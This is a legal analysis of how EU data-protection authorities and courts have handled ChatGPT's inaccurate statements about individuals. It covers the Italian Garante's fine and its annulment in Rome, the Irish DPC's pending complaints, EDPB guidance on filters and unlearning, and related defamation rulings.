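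In a later case, *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, 2022), two people wanted Google to remove links to articles that criticised companies they were connected with and that they said contained false claims. The CJEU held that the public's right to information does not protect a page if a significant part of it is inaccurate. The person making the request has to provide evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but does not need to win a case against the publisher first. The search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself.

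The judgment helps Schrems in one respect, because he can prove his date of birth with a single document and OpenAI could not defend the false date as something the public has a right to know. But a date is a small part of a biography, so the judgment would not support removing everything about him. It points towards correcting only the date, which OpenAI said it could not do.

Google can remove a link because the page has a fixed address, but ChatGPT writes a new answer each time, so the same error can return in different words. The procedure also depends on people finding the error and complaining. Schrems could check his own date of birth, but most people will never know what ChatGPT tells others about them. The accuracy principle requires controllers to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data even when nobody has complained.

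### What the EDPB's 2026 draft accepts

In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. It treats this as a risk to the people concerned, which makes it harder for a developer to justify collecting their data. To reduce the risk, it suggests that developers let people object before collection starts, for example through an opt-out list.

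The draft is most specific about special categories of data, such as health, political opinions or sexual orientation. If ChatGPT revealed such data despite OpenAI's precautions, OpenAI would have to act immediately, for example by strengthening its output filters or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, it should also consider unlearning. If unlearning can one day guarantee that specific data has been removed, the EDPB would accept it as an alternative to filters or retraining.

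These passages do not cover a date of birth, which is not special category data. OpenAI could still argue that if filters are an acceptable first response for medical information, they should be acceptable for a birthday. That argument is reasonable for erasure, but the EDPB's aim in these passages is to stop sensitive information from spreading, and a filter can do that without making the information accurate. The EDPB also warns that its reasoning, taken from another CJEU judgment on search engines, is not a general exemption from the rules on sensitive data. Developers must monitor output constantly and be able to show that their measures work.

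Because the draft accepts filters for now, developers have little reason to invest in unlearning. In August 2025, before the draft appeared, Pesch accepted that filters may adequately protect people in individual cases, partly because unlearning can expose others. But she pointed out that nobody can reliably detect hallucinations, so a filter can usually catch a false statement only after someone has reported it. She would require providers to support their claims about what is feasible and effective with research that others can check. OpenAI would then have to show test results for a filter that removes only Schrems's date of birth, or for an edit that corrects it, before an authority accepted that neither is possible.

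## Has any authority or court enforced the accuracy principle against ChatGPT?

An authority investigating ChatGPT's accuracy could demand such test results, but no European authority appears to have reached a final decision on the issue. Italy's Garante came closest. In January 2024 it charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle, but ten months later it referred that charge to Ireland's DPC without deciding it. A court in Rome has since annulled the Garante's whole decision, and the DPC now leads on the accuracy question.

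### The Italian charge

The Garante continued its investigation after lifting the 2023 ban on ChatGPT and notified OpenAI of several suspected breaches on 26 January 2024. It argued that generating inaccurate or outdated personal data conflicts with the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d).

The final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), sets out OpenAI's defence:

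- OpenAI had warned users since the launch, including in a pop-up window, that answers might be inaccurate.
- It had published its own tests of GPT-4's accuracy. It also cited a study from November 2023 in which its models hallucinated less than those of its main competitors.
- It tried to correct reported errors by training the model further before it fell back on removing the person's information from answers.
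- It could not make a language model 100% accurate. It was improving accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because people should rely on it as an accurate source.

The comparison with competitors does not show that OpenAI took every reasonable step, because the whole industry could be doing too little. OpenAI also told the Garante that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information about anyone who is not a public figure, but the answer about Holmen shows that this training did not always work.

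At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI argued that users had presumably suffered no harm, because it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between November 2022 and March 2023. Yet on 27 March 2023 Olejnik had asked it to correct his biography. OpenAI may have meant only requests from Italy. Even so, a lack of requests is weak evidence that no one was harmed, because most people never see what ChatGPT tells others about them.

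### Did the Garante find a breach?

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. No part of the fine was for inaccurate output:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training before launch, poor privacy information and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of a data breach in March 2023 | €320,000 |
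| Failure to carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |

Summaries of the decision disagree about whether it also found a breach of the accuracy principle, because its wording is ambiguous. The passage on accuracy comes under the heading "Le violazioni accertate" ("The violations established"), and the order sending the file to Ireland refers to "the violation" of Article 5(1)(d). However, the Garante left Article 5(1)(d) out of its list of the provisions it found OpenAI had breached. It also ended the passage on accuracy by saying that it could not proceed because it lacked competence, meaning the legal power to decide. The decision is therefore best read as leaving the accuracy charge open.

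The Garante distinguished between completed and continuing violations. It considered that it could still punish violations completed before 15 February 2024, when Ireland's DPC became OpenAI's lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule. Any violation still continuing on that date was for the DPC to handle. OpenAI's failure to report the data breach, for example, was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed.

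The Garante treated the alleged accuracy breach as continuing, partly because OpenAI had said in its defence that its models and its methods for making them accurate were in constant development. The Garante concluded that the problem it had raised in March 2023 was far from resolved. It also sent Ireland the question of whether OpenAI's "legitimate interests" were a valid legal basis for training on personal data.

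In its decision, the Garante cited the point about warnings in the taskforce's report, but described the remaining duty as one to work towards accuracy. That description fits a duty to take reasonable steps better than a duty to eliminate every error. The Garante did not assess whether OpenAI's steps were adequate.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first ground, that the Garante was no longer competent when it decided the case, and annulled the decision.

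OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the DPC formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened its case, lawfully in the court's view, but had not decided it. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up in the EU during an investigation. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante therefore no longer had competence when it adopted its decision in November 2024, nine months after the DPC recognised the subsidiary.

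The Garante replied that the opinion covers only continuing breaches. The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The EDPB wrote that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which does not exclude completed ones.
- An authority has to know whether it is competent before it examines the merits. Under the Garante's approach, it would first have to examine each breach to find out whether it was continuing.
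- The approach could divide one investigation among several authorities, as it had here.

The court also noted that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland. It found that no exception to the one-stop-shop rule applied, including the power to take urgent provisional measures.

The court's reasoning about the risk of dividing a case is persuasive. Under the Garante's approach, Italy would have judged what OpenAI told people about its use of their data, while Ireland judged whether ChatGPT's statements about them were accurate, even though OpenAI's warnings were part of its defence on accuracy. But a drawback of the court's rule is that a company under investigation can have the case moved by establishing itself in another member state, and the new authority may take years to reach a decision. The EDPB's opinion does at least allow the new lead authority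 to use the evidence the first one collected.

The court decided the case on competence and did not examine the other nine grounds. Its judgment therefore does not clear OpenAI of the breaches for which the Garante fined it, or decide whether ChatGPT's output has to be accurate. OpenAI had asked the court to annul only the fine and the information campaign, but the court annulled the entire decision, including the order sending the accuracy charge to Ireland. This should make little practical difference, since by the court's reasoning the whole file belonged in Ireland.

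The judgment was at first instance, and Italian law allowed a further challenge before the Court of Cassation on points of law.

### The complaints in Ireland

noyb (2025) keeps a public log of the Holmen complaint. In November 2026 the log still listed the case as pending. The last entry, dated 30 June 2025, records an update from the DPC as the new lead authority. Meyerdierks and Jansen also wrote in October 2026 that the DPC was handling the complaint.

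The Court of Rome's reasoning suggests that the Irish DPC should handle the other two complaints as well. Olejnik complained to the Polish authority in 2023, before OpenAI had a recognised EU establishment, but his case would have to move to the DPC if it was still pending in February 2024. Schrems complained in Austria two months after the DPC had become lead authority. Neither complaint appears to have produced a final decision on accuracy.

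The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the new inquiries the DPC announced that year, none of which concerned OpenAI. They concerned children's health records at an Irish hospital, TikTok's transfers of data to China, and the use of public posts on X to train the Grok models. The X inquiry covers matters such as lawfulness and transparency, so it may not produce a ruling on false output. However, the DPC can deal with a complaint without opening a large inquiry into the company.

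Most cross-border complaints in Ireland end without a ruling. Of the 208 that the DPC concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and six in a decision. If OpenAI satisfied Schrems by correcting his date of birth, the DPC might never rule on whether the company had to correct it.

None of the six decisions was about statements made by AI. One concerned a person who wanted Microsoft to remove three links about their conviction for sexual offences from its search engine, Bing. Microsoft removed one because it considered the page less reliable, and kept the other two. The DPC found no breach. This suggests the DPC will let a company weigh the reliability of information against the public's interest in it, but the conviction was real, so the decision is a poor guide to how the DPC would treat an invented crime.

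Contested cases can also take a long time. One complaint concerns a 2018 request to Meta for personal data. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court that December.

If the DPC plans to rule on ChatGPT's accuracy, it must first send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If the DPC does not follow their objections, the dispute goes to the EDPB for a binding decision. The authorities behind the taskforce's report could therefore object to a draft that accepted warnings as enough to meet the accuracy principle.

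### How the DPC supervises OpenAI

Besides handling complaints and inquiries, the DPC advises companies on products before and after launch. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a report on this work, which covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. OpenAI was among the companies it had supervised. The DPC said it had secured significant improvements in companies' legal basis for using data, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children, but it did not mention accuracy.

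The Data Protection Commission's report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) groups its observations on AI technologies under six headings: transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decision-making. Accuracy has no heading, which suggests it was not among the DPC's main concerns, although it could still have come up in its dealings with individual companies.

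Supervision also differs from enforcement. The DPC describes it as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and most of the DPC's AI engagements led to recommendations. Through supervision, the DPC could press OpenAI for better safeguards against false statements, but Holmen would not learn from a recommendation whether the company had broken the law.

The Data Protection Commission's most recent public intervention on AI, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns AI agents with access to people's email and private messages rather than accuracy. Several companies had planned to train models on data from such messages, and the DPC obtained commitments that they would not. This shows that the DPC can change companies' plans quickly without a formal decision, at least when it considers a practice clearly unlawful, but it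 is much less clear what counts as a reasonable step towards accuracy.

### The wider taskforce

In February 2025 the EDPB extended the ChatGPT taskforce's remit to the enforcement of data protection law against AI in general, a step its members had earlier voted down. It also announced a quick response team for urgent cases. Authorities can now use the taskforce to coordinate on other companies' chatbots, which make the same kinds of error. But the taskforce still cannot decide complaints or impose fines, so Holmen and Schrems cannot get a ruling from it.

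### What courts have done under other laws

People can also go to court over false statements without relying on the GDPR. Campact, a German campaign organisation, did so after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, claimed on X that the organisation received taxpayers' money. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction prohibiting xAI from repeating the claim. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it appeared on Grok's account.

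In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, without a trial, in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge considered OpenAI's warnings and the fact that the journalist had not believed the answer. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed.

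The Georgia ruling shows that a warning can defeat a defamation claim, because defamation depends partly on how a reader would understand the statement. The taskforce, however, did not accept warnings as enough under the accuracy principle.

The remedies also differ. A court can grant an injunction like Campact's within weeks, and it stops a company from repeating a particular claim, but it does not require the company to show how it prevents similar errors about other people. A data protection authority can demand that evidence and order changes to the whole service. It can also act on errors that damage nobody's reputation, such as the wrong date of birth for Schrems, and on answers that only the person concerned has seen. Defamation law usually requires the statement to have reached someone else, so Holmen would have difficulty bringing a claim if nobody but him received the murder story.

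Campact, on the other hand, could not have used the accuracy principle at all, because it is an organisation.

### The proposal to redefine personal data

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, could affect these claims. It would amend the GDPR so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The change can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on it.

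The new definition would probably not defeat the complaints about ChatGPT's answers, because the answers named Holmen and Schrems, so OpenAI could easily identify both. OpenAI would have a better argument if an answer described someone without naming them and only a neighbour or colleague would recognise the person.

The change could matter more for the trained model. OpenAI could argue that it cannot identify anyone by looking at the model's parameters, so the parameters are not personal data in its hands and nobody can demand their correction. Its opponents would reply that OpenAI very likely has a means of identifying people, because it can prompt the model with a person's name.
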